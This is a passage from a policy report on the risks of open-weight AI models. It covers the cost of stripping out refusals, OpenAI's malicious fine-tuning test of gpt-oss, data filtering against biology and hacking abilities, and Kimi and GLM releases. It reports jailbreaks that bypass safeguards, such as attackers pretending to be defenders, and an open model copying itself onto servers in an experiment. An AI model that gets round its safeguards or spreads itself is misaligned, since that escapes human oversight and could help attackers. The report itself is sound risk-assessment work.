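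These estimates cover supply, but prices also depend on demand. If businesses want 4.6 times as much computing as a year ago, an attacker may still pay the same hourly price. The long fall in the cost of removing refusals did not depend on cheaper chips.

### Free tiers and identity checks

Free tiers remove the cost of small jobs, as the Colab result shows. Companies limit how much each free account can do, but someone can get around the limit by opening a dozen accounts. Identity checks would help by holding each person to one account.

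A compute provider can verify who a customer is much more easily than it can tell what the customer is doing. Five minutes of fine-tuning on one processor to remove refusals looks like the ordinary work of many other customers, such as fine-tuning to improve translation. A project that occupies thousands of processors for weeks stands out, and a provider could reasonably ask what it is for. Checks therefore work best against large projects, which most attackers cannot afford anyway, and worst against the removal of refusals, which costs so little that an attacker could use a stolen account or a home computer instead.

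Records of who rented what may still help after an attack. Similarly, the download page for the tenth model in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* lets everyone download the file but records their accounts. An investigator who already suspected somebody could check that list, but it would not show whether the suspect got the file from a friend.

### Harms that need little computing

Raising the price of running models would barely reduce some harms. According to 10a Labs, 41% of altered models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop. Olejnik's propaganda personas needed only slightly larger models. Suppose a scam message is 200 tokens long and output costs $1 per million tokens. A dollar then buys 5,000 messages. If the price rose tenfold, a dollar would still buy 500, and the scammer's main difficulty would be finding people who believe the messages.

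Sexual images of real people are another example. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the site's content policy. A single picture can harm the person it shows. A single answer containing dangerous information can also lead to harm, if it gives an attacker the one thing they lack.

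Price matters more when an attack takes many attempts or very long ones, such as searching a large program for flaws or running a group of agents for weeks. It also matters for adding skills to a model or training one from scratch.

### The ceiling on tamper resistance

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove from the weights. The natural measure is what removal costs, and this cost has a ceiling, because nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equally capable model without one. An attacker has a third option as well, which is to find a comparable model that somebody else has released without protection. What the attacker has to pay is therefore

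barrier = min(U, T, A)

where U is the cost of undoing the safeguard, T is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch and A is the cost of getting an unprotected alternative.

T probably overstates the most an attacker would have to spend. A full training run covers subjects from French grammar to tax law, but an attacker who wants help with one subject can start from a model already trained on the rest. Teaching it the missing subject might cost far less than T.

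The training cost, T, also falls over time. At the rate Chan and colleagues assumed, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $100,000 in five years and $10,000 in seven and a half. By then, even a perfect safeguard would give little protection, because an attacker could ignore the protected model and train another.

Falling costs limit how long a safeguard can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. Suppose a government wants three years to prepare its defences, and wants to keep the ability from anyone with less than $10,000 until then. If costs halve every nine months, they will fall sixteenfold in three years, so undoing the safeguard would have to cost $160,000 today. If they halve every six months, it would have to cost $640,000. Both figures are far above the $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

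These costs are also far below the tens of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model, so the ceiling is not yet a problem for models of that size. A method that raised U to $1 million would put removal beyond most criminals for several years. Leaving dangerous material out of training is one attempt to raise U, because the attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge. The ceiling matters more for small and specialized models, where T is already low, and for anyone hoping that a safeguard will last for decades.

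For general-purpose models, A is likely to be the lowest of the three for some time. If one developer makes its safeguards very expensive to remove but a rival releases a similar model without any, A is close to zero and the first developer's work protects nobody. A tamper-resistant safeguard is therefore most useful on a model that is well ahead of every other open model, and it stays that useful only until another catches up.

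Cost also deters some attackers much more than others. A cost of $10,000 would stop a bored teenager and most small-time scammers, but it would hardly affect a state or a group that already expects to spend several times as much on a laboratory.

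## OpenAI's test of malicious fine-tuning before releasing gpt-oss

A developer can learn what a well-funded attacker might do with a model by trying the same thing before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released on August 5. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. They did not publish the retrained weights.

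Until then, developers had mostly estimated the harm from an open release by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI objected that refusal rates measure only the model as released, and a determined attacker will modify it.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning (training through practice), the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on processor time. Such an attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

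That last limit has more to do with skill than money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts training for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour, this would cost $4.2 million, which the assumed attacker might be able to afford. The full cost of developing the model was surely much higher, since OpenAI also had to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

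Few criminals fit this description. OpenAI chose a strong attacker to find an upper limit on what attackers could gain from fine-tuning. It reasoned that if someone this capable gains little, weaker attackers should gain less.

### What the researchers trained

Removing the model's refusals was easier than making it more skilled. It took one extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

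For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had found that browsing raised scores on biology tests. They used public and in-house sets of biology questions and built a new set about finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where models were furthest behind human experts.

For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a program or a small system to find a hidden string of text. The model practised on 264 challenges, including some from high-school and college contests, using standard security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions and saved the professional-level contests for the final test.

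### How the models scored

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, then one of its best hosted models, and with three open-weight models from competitors: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had found a way around them.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open rivals |
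|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (biology) | about 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error |
| Tacit Knowledge (biology) | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (biology) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (biology) | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | – | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
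| Professional hacking contests | – | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, no hints | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

OpenAI calculated the expert scores differently across tests, so a score of 80% on one test does not mean that its experts were better than those who scored lower on another.

The largest change came on Gryphon Free Response. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one scored higher than the experts. But other open models did about as well as the retrained model once the researchers used cleverly worded prompts to get past their refusals, so the knowledge was already widely available. On TroubleshootingBench, even the released gpt-oss scored higher than the other open models, though every model scored below the experts. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser.

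The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge means very little. The study tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, whereas the model card used the released version and ranks o3 first. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The more informative result is that the best models, open and hosted, scored within five points of the experts' 80%.

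SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran its own tests and found the retrained gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3, although their average scores were similar.

The model's hacking improved so little that the gain could be due to chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The browser also helped little, since the model did not use it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. The model mostly failed in ordinary ways, such as wasting time on slow commands, giving up on promising ideas or guessing the answer.

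### More attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI estimated how far this would get them with a formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in a single attempt, and α describes how much the attempts differ from one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, as in the illustrative calculation at the start. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. For example, if p is 10% and α is 0.5, 100 attempts have the same chance of success as ten independent ones, which is 65% instead of almost 100%.

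OpenAI estimated from the scores on professional contests that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws could make that many attempts. Hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention, so monitoring by the target still matters even when no provider is monitoring how the model is used.

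In biology, the researchers asked the model the same question many times and took its most common answer, but this did not improve the scores. Repetition helps most when an attacker can tell which attempt worked, as with a break-in. A correct answer about a laboratory problem looks much like a wrong one until somebody tests it.

### How much the weak results prove

The experiment is evidence that a private attacker could not have turned gpt-oss into a far more dangerous model in 2025. It is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning can do in general, because Z.ai made large gains through fine-tuning with GLM-5.3, though it had far more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed.

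OpenAI's training data for this test was also limited. It covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real examples of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them. The agent software was simple, and other researchers had already done better by dividing the work among several agents. OpenAI also did not add back the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original training data, though doing so might have raised the biology scores. A capable attacker could therefore have gone further than OpenAI did.

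### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI concluded that malicious fine-tuning could not bring gpt-oss up to the company's "High" risk threshold, and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level, and the retrained gpt-oss was generally no better than o3. Both models were well below High in hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

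The margin in biology may have been small. In July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. If open models trailed hosted ones by six to twelve months, they could be expected to reach that level between January and July 2026.

At first, OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, another open model, and gpt-oss scored a few points higher on SecureBio's tests. During the testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found that they came close enough to gpt-oss that releasing it would not be a significant advance.

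So two other companies had made releasing gpt-oss easier to justify, without any change to the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI had delayed the model in July for more safety tests. A developer whose model fails this kind of comparison could pass it later by waiting for rivals to catch up, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

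### How small marginal risks add up

Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of some dangerous skill, and serious attacks become practical at 70. Developers agree to release a model only if it scores at most 3 points higher than the best open model already available.

| Model | Best open score before | New score | Allowed by the 3-point rule? | Allowed by a fixed limit of 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
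| First release | 50 | 53 | Yes | Yes |
| Second release | 53 | 56 | Yes | Yes |
| Sixth release | 65 | 68 | Yes | Yes |
| Seventh release | 68 | 71 | Yes | No |
| The 71-point model, if it came first | 50 | 71 | No | No |

The 3-point rule would allow the 71-point model after six smaller releases but not before them. The order of events changes the outcome, so the rule meets Page's test for path dependence. A fixed limit would block the model in either case.

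The baseline also cannot fall, because nobody can recall the earlier models. If one developer ignores the rule and publishes a 65-point model, the baseline rises, and developers who follow the rule can then release a 68-point model. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's scores were uncertain by several points, so a series of 3-point steps could pass without any one of them looking like a real increase.

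OpenAI advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases gradually pushed open models to High.

Models with similar scores can also differ in how much they cost to run. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 GB. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b and need more than one 80 GB processor. A new model that is much cheaper to run than its rivals could give more people access to the same abilities, even if it is no more capable. OpenAI acknowledged that ease of use might matter, but based its estimate of marginal risk on test scores alone.

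### The case for judging each release by its marginal risk

A developer controls only its own release. Suppose existing open models create a 3% chance of a serious attack each year, and a new one would raise it to 3.1%. Withholding the new model would avoid at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, and researchers and businesses would lose a useful model. A developer that looked only at the total risk might withhold a model that attackers hardly need.

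This is a good argument about a single decision. But if 30 developers each added a tenth of a percentage point, together they would double the risk from 3% to 6%, even though each could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Pollution works the same way, and the usual remedy is to set a limit on the total.

The calculation also leaves out how a release affects later ones. Competitors can study a new open model, build on it and cite it as the new baseline, so the next one may arrive sooner. Some of the risk from those later models should arguably count against the earlier release, although nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much.

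Even choosing the baseline is difficult. OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain the rival models or give them the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the claim that its marginal risk was small. But the test did not establish how dangerous the rivals could become. If fine-tuning could have brought one of them to High, gpt-oss would have added little risk only because a model that could be made that dangerous was already public.

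### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In October, METR (2025) published an account of its part in the review.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one.

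The reviewers saw an early draft, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a retrained version of o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. The draft's preliminary results were also for o4-mini, and METR made its recommendations before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss-120b. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be achievable within 14 business days. Reviewers could propose additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities.

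METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In response, OpenAI made the study noticeably better. It fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and retested all the models. It also added training data about faulty protocols, described its assumed attacker more clearly and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight.

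ProtocolQA received so much attention because o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests then in use, which made ProtocolQA especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. OpenAI received a recommendation to drop it from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not, and added TroubleshootingBench, on which all the models also fell short of experts. Both decisions are reasonable, but they show how much a model's rating can depend on the choice of tests.

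METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them or how it had recorded them. METR considered this request only partly met.

METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from the improved model, and OpenAI's limit on a single attacker's budget does not account for the start-up's training.

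### Who sets the thresholds

Özcan and colleagues criticize OpenAI's decision because it compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, relied on the company's own framework and had no external oversight. Outside reviewers improved the experiment, but they had no power to stop the release, and the public cannot check how close gpt-oss came to High. However, OpenAI published far more about its reasoning than most developers of open models do, and critics can identify the weak points largely because the company described its method.

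Zhang notes that companies' thresholds are largely untested and that it is unclear whether developers would keep to them under pressure. A company that has spent millions on a model has an interest in finding it safe enough to release.

The best recent proposal for open-weight models is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. It argues that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because its developer cannot choose or monitor who uses it.

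OpenAI applied the same High threshold to gpt-oss as to its hosted models. It accounted for part of the difference between open and hosted models by testing a maliciously fine-tuned version, which is a stricter test than measuring the model as released. But this test does not account for the number of people who might use an open model or for the loss of monitoring, which are both reasons to want a wider margin below High than a hosted model would need.

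Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model is green, and a developer may release it freely, if even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. A developer should release a yellow model gradually or only to approved users, and should not release a red one. They would also let the limits depend on how well society can withstand an attack, so a release that was too dangerous a year earlier could become acceptable if defences improved.

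Tse and colleagues do not give numerical limits for open models. They suggest lighter checks for models well below the best hosted ones, which has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison with rivals. As hosted models improve, an open model of a given ability falls further behind them and qualifies for less scrutiny, even though it is just as useful to an attacker. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of past releases should change the threshold.

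### After gpt-oss

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, and Özcan and colleagues found no comparable evaluation from either. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, who call testing under malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step", mention no such test in their account of that release. As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have published a test as thorough as the one for gpt-oss with any later open release.

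The scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By May 2026, an open Qwen model was copying itself onto simple servers in Palisade's experiment. The tests differ, but OpenAI's hacking result clearly gives no reassurance about current open models. Zhang reports that an open DeepSeek model had already outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests by December 2025.

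Developers are also finding it harder to show that any leading model is below a threshold. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers of open models reach the same point, they will no longer be able to argue, as OpenAI did, that their model is below the threshold even after malicious fine-tuning. They could still argue that it adds little to what is already available, and each release would make that argument easier to make.

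## Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data before they publish its weights. An attacker who fine-tunes the model for malicious use must then teach it the missing material as well as remove its refusals. Teaching the material is harder, and how much harder seems to depend on what the developer left out.

### The 2023 hackathon

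Much of the early worry about open weights and biology goes back to a hackathon described by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Participants played attackers trying to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. They typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, one that still had its refusals and one, nicknamed "Spicy", that had been fine-tuned to remove them. The first usually refused, while Spicy gave some participants nearly all the key information they would have needed to get the virus.

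The hackathon had no control group using only a search engine. Comparing the two versions of Llama shows what information the refusals blocked, but it does not measure marginal risk, because the text Llama learned from was largely public. Suppose participants with Spicy found eight of ten key facts. That would be alarming if people with a search engine found two, but much less so if they found seven.

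Gopal and colleagues also expected that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. This is convincing if a safeguard means something developers add to a model that already has the knowledge. The hackathon did not test a model that had never learned it.

### How a filter works

A large model learns from hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so any filter has to use little compute per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI and AISI built a four-step filter for biology.

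1. A language model reads about 24,000 documents on potentially dangerous biology and lists their characteristic terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This clears about 92% of the documents at almost no cost.
3. A small model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, reads what remains and estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted material.
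4. The developer drops the documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains on the rest, adding other text to make up the difference.

Filtering everything took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost roughly $6,000 at $2 an hour per processor. The third step used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

A stricter threshold removes more dangerous documents but also more useful science. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. For the main part of training, they skipped the third step and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total. In one version, they used the third step for the final part of training, where the small model classified nearly half of the documents caught by the keyword search as acceptable. This reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5%.

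A developer has to decide which dangerous material to leave out of training before it knows how capable the model will be. If it guesses wrong, correcting the mistake means repeating the training run, which may cost tens of millions of dollars.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in what the filter had removed. The researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons.

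Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, although guessing among the four options should score only 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

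The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted strongly at the end, whereas earlier defences, which developers apply to a finished model, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning did not weaken the filtered models' resistance either. But training on harmless encyclopedia text soon undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

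This is a big improvement on other defences, but the attack was small. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training and took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour for each processor. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker for gpt-oss had at least $1 million. Deep Ignorance gives only a lower limit on the cost of undoing a filter.

Computing power may not be an attacker's main obstacle, though. The researchers already had an ideal collection of documents for the attack, since they had used it to build the filter. A real attacker would have to find and assemble such a collection, and know enough biology to judge what belonged in it.

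The questions test whether a model remembers facts, which is much easier than helping someone through a difficult project. It is also unclear whether the result holds for models a hundred times larger. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then added the results to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess.

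### Giving the information back

A model trained without dangerous material can still use that material if it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested filtered models on them with and without the abstract. The models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

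This matters more now that most agents can search the web. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, access to a browser raised biology scores, and anyone running an open-weight model can connect it to a browser.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the information could read it without the model, so the model adds little. Like the hackathon objection, this is partly right, but it depends on the user. An expert who has found the right paper hardly needs a chatbot to explain it. A novice may not know which paper to look for or may misunderstand it, and a model with good general knowledge of biology could help with both problems. Filtering is therefore probably most effective against people who know too little to supply the missing information themselves.

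For hosted models, the same weakness can be an advantage. A provider could filter the training data for the model it offers to everyone and give vetted scientists access to a separate database of sensitive material, but nobody can enforce that arrangement once the weights are public.

### Models that read genomes

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reported a much less encouraging result. The study tested Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of prose. Biologists use such models to predict how a change to a gene will affect an organism. Its developers had deliberately trained Evo 2 without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants.

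Their framework, BioRiskEval, has three parts. The first measures how well a model predicts the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans. The second compares the model's estimates of what mutations do with laboratory measurements from 16 existing data sets. The third compares its estimates of how severe influenza strains are in mice with laboratory measurements. Wei and colleagues tested how quickly fine-tuning restored each ability in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

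When the fine-tuning data included close relatives of a missing species, the model needed only 50 steps, or less than an hour on one processor, to predict that species about as well as harmless DNA of the kind it had originally learned from. Recovery was much harder for more distantly related species. When a whole genus (the next level up) was held out of the fine-tuning data, 1,000 steps improved the predictions by about 20% in one case, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other.

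| Material left out | Computing spent on fine-tuning | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Text on dangerous biology (Deep Ignorance) | 34 processor-hours | Little |
| One viral species, with its relatives supplied | 0.7 processor-hours | Prediction about as good as for familiar DNA |
| One viral genus, with its relatives supplied | Roughly 14 to 29 processor-hours | A modest gain in one case, none in the other |
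| Effects of mutations in human viruses | 29 processor-hours | About the level of an unfiltered model |

The last row concerns an ability that was weak before filtering removed it. The correlation between the model's estimates and the laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is close to what an unfiltered protein model achieves, but it explains only about 3% of the variation.

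Wei and colleagues also argue that Evo 2 already had much of the knowledge before any fine-tuning. They fitted a simple statistical formula to the model's internal activity at that stage and got a correlation of 0.159. However, the same procedure gave about 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on genomes, so some of the correlation must come from the examples used to fit the formula rather than from Evo 2. The influenza test gave a larger correlation, 0.46 against about 0.26 for Llama, but it covered only one type of virus and 369 records.

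Wei and colleagues object to relying on filtering alone, but they say that filtering is not useless and that their findings do not show a real-world threat.

### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

The longest attacks in the two studies used similar amounts of computing but had nearly opposite results. One likely reason is that the studies removed different kinds of material from training.

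A model can usually learn the result of a particular experiment only from a document that reports it, because the rest of biology doesn't imply it. If the filter catches every such document, the model won't learn the result. An attacker then has to supply such facts more or less one by one.

The patterns behind a skill appear in many parts of the training data. Related viruses have similar genomes, so training on some of them gives a model most of what it needs to predict another. The results across genera fit this explanation, since fine-tuning helped less when the sequences had less in common. To remove the skill completely, a developer would also have to leave out data on related viruses, which might make the model useless to biologists.

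Hacking is probably closer to the second case. A programmer who understands how software handles memory also understands a good deal about how it can go wrong. Filtering out articles about break-ins would leave this knowledge in the model, and removing it would make the model worse at programming, which many customers pay for.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The studies also differed in the type of model and in how they measured success. A better experiment would remove a set of facts and a skill from the same model and see which came back first. In biology, though, facts and skills are hard to separate, because working out why a laboratory procedure failed takes both.

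### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published an unusually direct test of filtering hacking material out of training. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had steadily become better at attacking software during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

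Moonshot then gave Kimi K3.1 Pro recently disclosed flaws in real programs and counted how often it could turn one into a working attack within three attempts. The released model succeeded on 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the dangerous material left in. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

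The model gained 57 points over K3 without filtering and 48 with it, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. K3 had been out for only three months. Before its weights were public, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, had found K3 well below the leading American models at hacking.

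An attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more often. If the attempts were independent, the filtered model would succeed about 43% of the time on each one, and a fourth attempt would bring its total to 89%. This probably overstates the attacker's chances, because real attempts are not independent and the filtered model may never be able to do some tasks. Still, a safeguard that only forces an attacker to make one or two extra attempts gets weaker as computing gets cheaper.

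The experiment is good evidence that hacking ability can survive the removal of obvious hacking material, but weaker evidence about the kind of filtering O'Brien and colleagues did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in its first training run. Filtering from the start might have achieved more, but Moonshot would have had to pay to redo the first training run of a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

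The scores also don't measure how easily someone could restore the missing skill. Fine-tuning a model of this size is expensive, since at 16 bits per parameter the weights alone would fill the memory of about 70 processors with 80 GB each. But an attacker would be restoring less than ten points to a model that already programs very well, which should take far less training than building the skill from nothing.

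Most attackers wouldn't bother, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. For the same reason, the removal changed the marginal risk more than its size suggests. K3.1 Pro is about five points behind DeepSeek's model, and would have been about five points ahead without the removal.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. This offers limited reassurance because providers can monitor how people use hosted models, so an open model that trails them all can still be a large advance for someone who wants to avoid detection. The level of capability that Moonshot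 could release under this standard also rises as hosted models improve.

Moonshot also argues that open models let more organizations check their own software, especially old programs that nobody has reviewed for years. Attackers and defenders need much the same skill to find a flaw, so removing that skill from a model also hurts defenders. Filtering out dangerous biology is different, because few legitimate users of a general chatbot would miss the material.

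Moonshot AI posted the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Within days, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with an attack, but that a simple technique got harmful help on up to 99.4% of them. When refusals are this easy to bypass, safety depends much more on what the model never learned. The useful next test would be to fine-tune K3.1 Pro on security tasks and record how much it costs to get back to 90%, which outsiders can now do if they can afford the machines.

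### Between knowledge and a biological attack

Someone planning a biological attack has to obtain a dangerous organism, keep it alive, produce enough of it and spread it, without falling ill or attracting attention. Written instructions help with some of this, but much of the rest depends on practical skill that people normally learn by working beside someone who has it. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, even the best models were worse than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

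The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed even though it had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. It killed people with a chemical weapon instead. One group's failure thirty years ago is weak evidence, but it suggests that determination and information were not enough for a successful biological attack.

The kind of help a group gets matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has five stages and the group has a 30% chance of getting through each.

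| Help from a model | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24% |
| One stage rises to 90% | 0.73% |
| Every stage rises to 50% | 3.1% |

Supplying the missing facts for one stage triples the chance of success, but it stays below 1%. Moderate help with every stage raises it far more. A filter that removes specific facts targets the kind of help in the second row. It would do less against an assistant that could look at each failure and suggest what to try next, because that ability comes mostly from knowledge of ordinary biology and general reasoning.

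Cheap computing also matters less here than it does for scams or hacking, because each laboratory attempt takes time, materials and space, and gives somebody another chance to notice. But a single successful attempt might do serious damage if the disease spreads by itself, while a scammer needs thousands of successes, so a small probability of success is not reassuring on its own.

The obstacles can also change. Better laboratory automation and models that give good practical advice would lower some of them, while defenders can raise others. For example, many companies that make DNA to order screen what their customers ask for. This screening can catch an attacker even if nobody is monitoring the model, and it works equally well whether the customer has used a hosted chatbot, an altered open model or a textbook.

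## GLM-5.3 and the software vulnerabilities of autumn 2026

If a capable open-weight model does serious harm, hacking is a likely place for that harm to appear first, because breaking into software requires no laboratory and an attacker who fails can try again within minutes. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched a hosted model that Anthropic had kept off the market because it considered the model too dangerous. Two months later, administrators around the world were shutting down servers because of critical flaws in widely used software.

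People on both sides had predicted what such a model would do, so these months are the closest thing yet to a real-world test of the argument. The test is messy because hosted models, human researchers and several open models were all looking for flaws at the same time, and attackers seldom disclose which tools they use.

### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. Anthropic let selected defenders use it through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling access. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

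Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, about a week later hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, sometimes just by claiming to be protecting their own company. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argued that people were worrying about the wrong model. He says organized crime has no single bottleneck, so a moderately capable agent that criminals can run privately might help them at many points.

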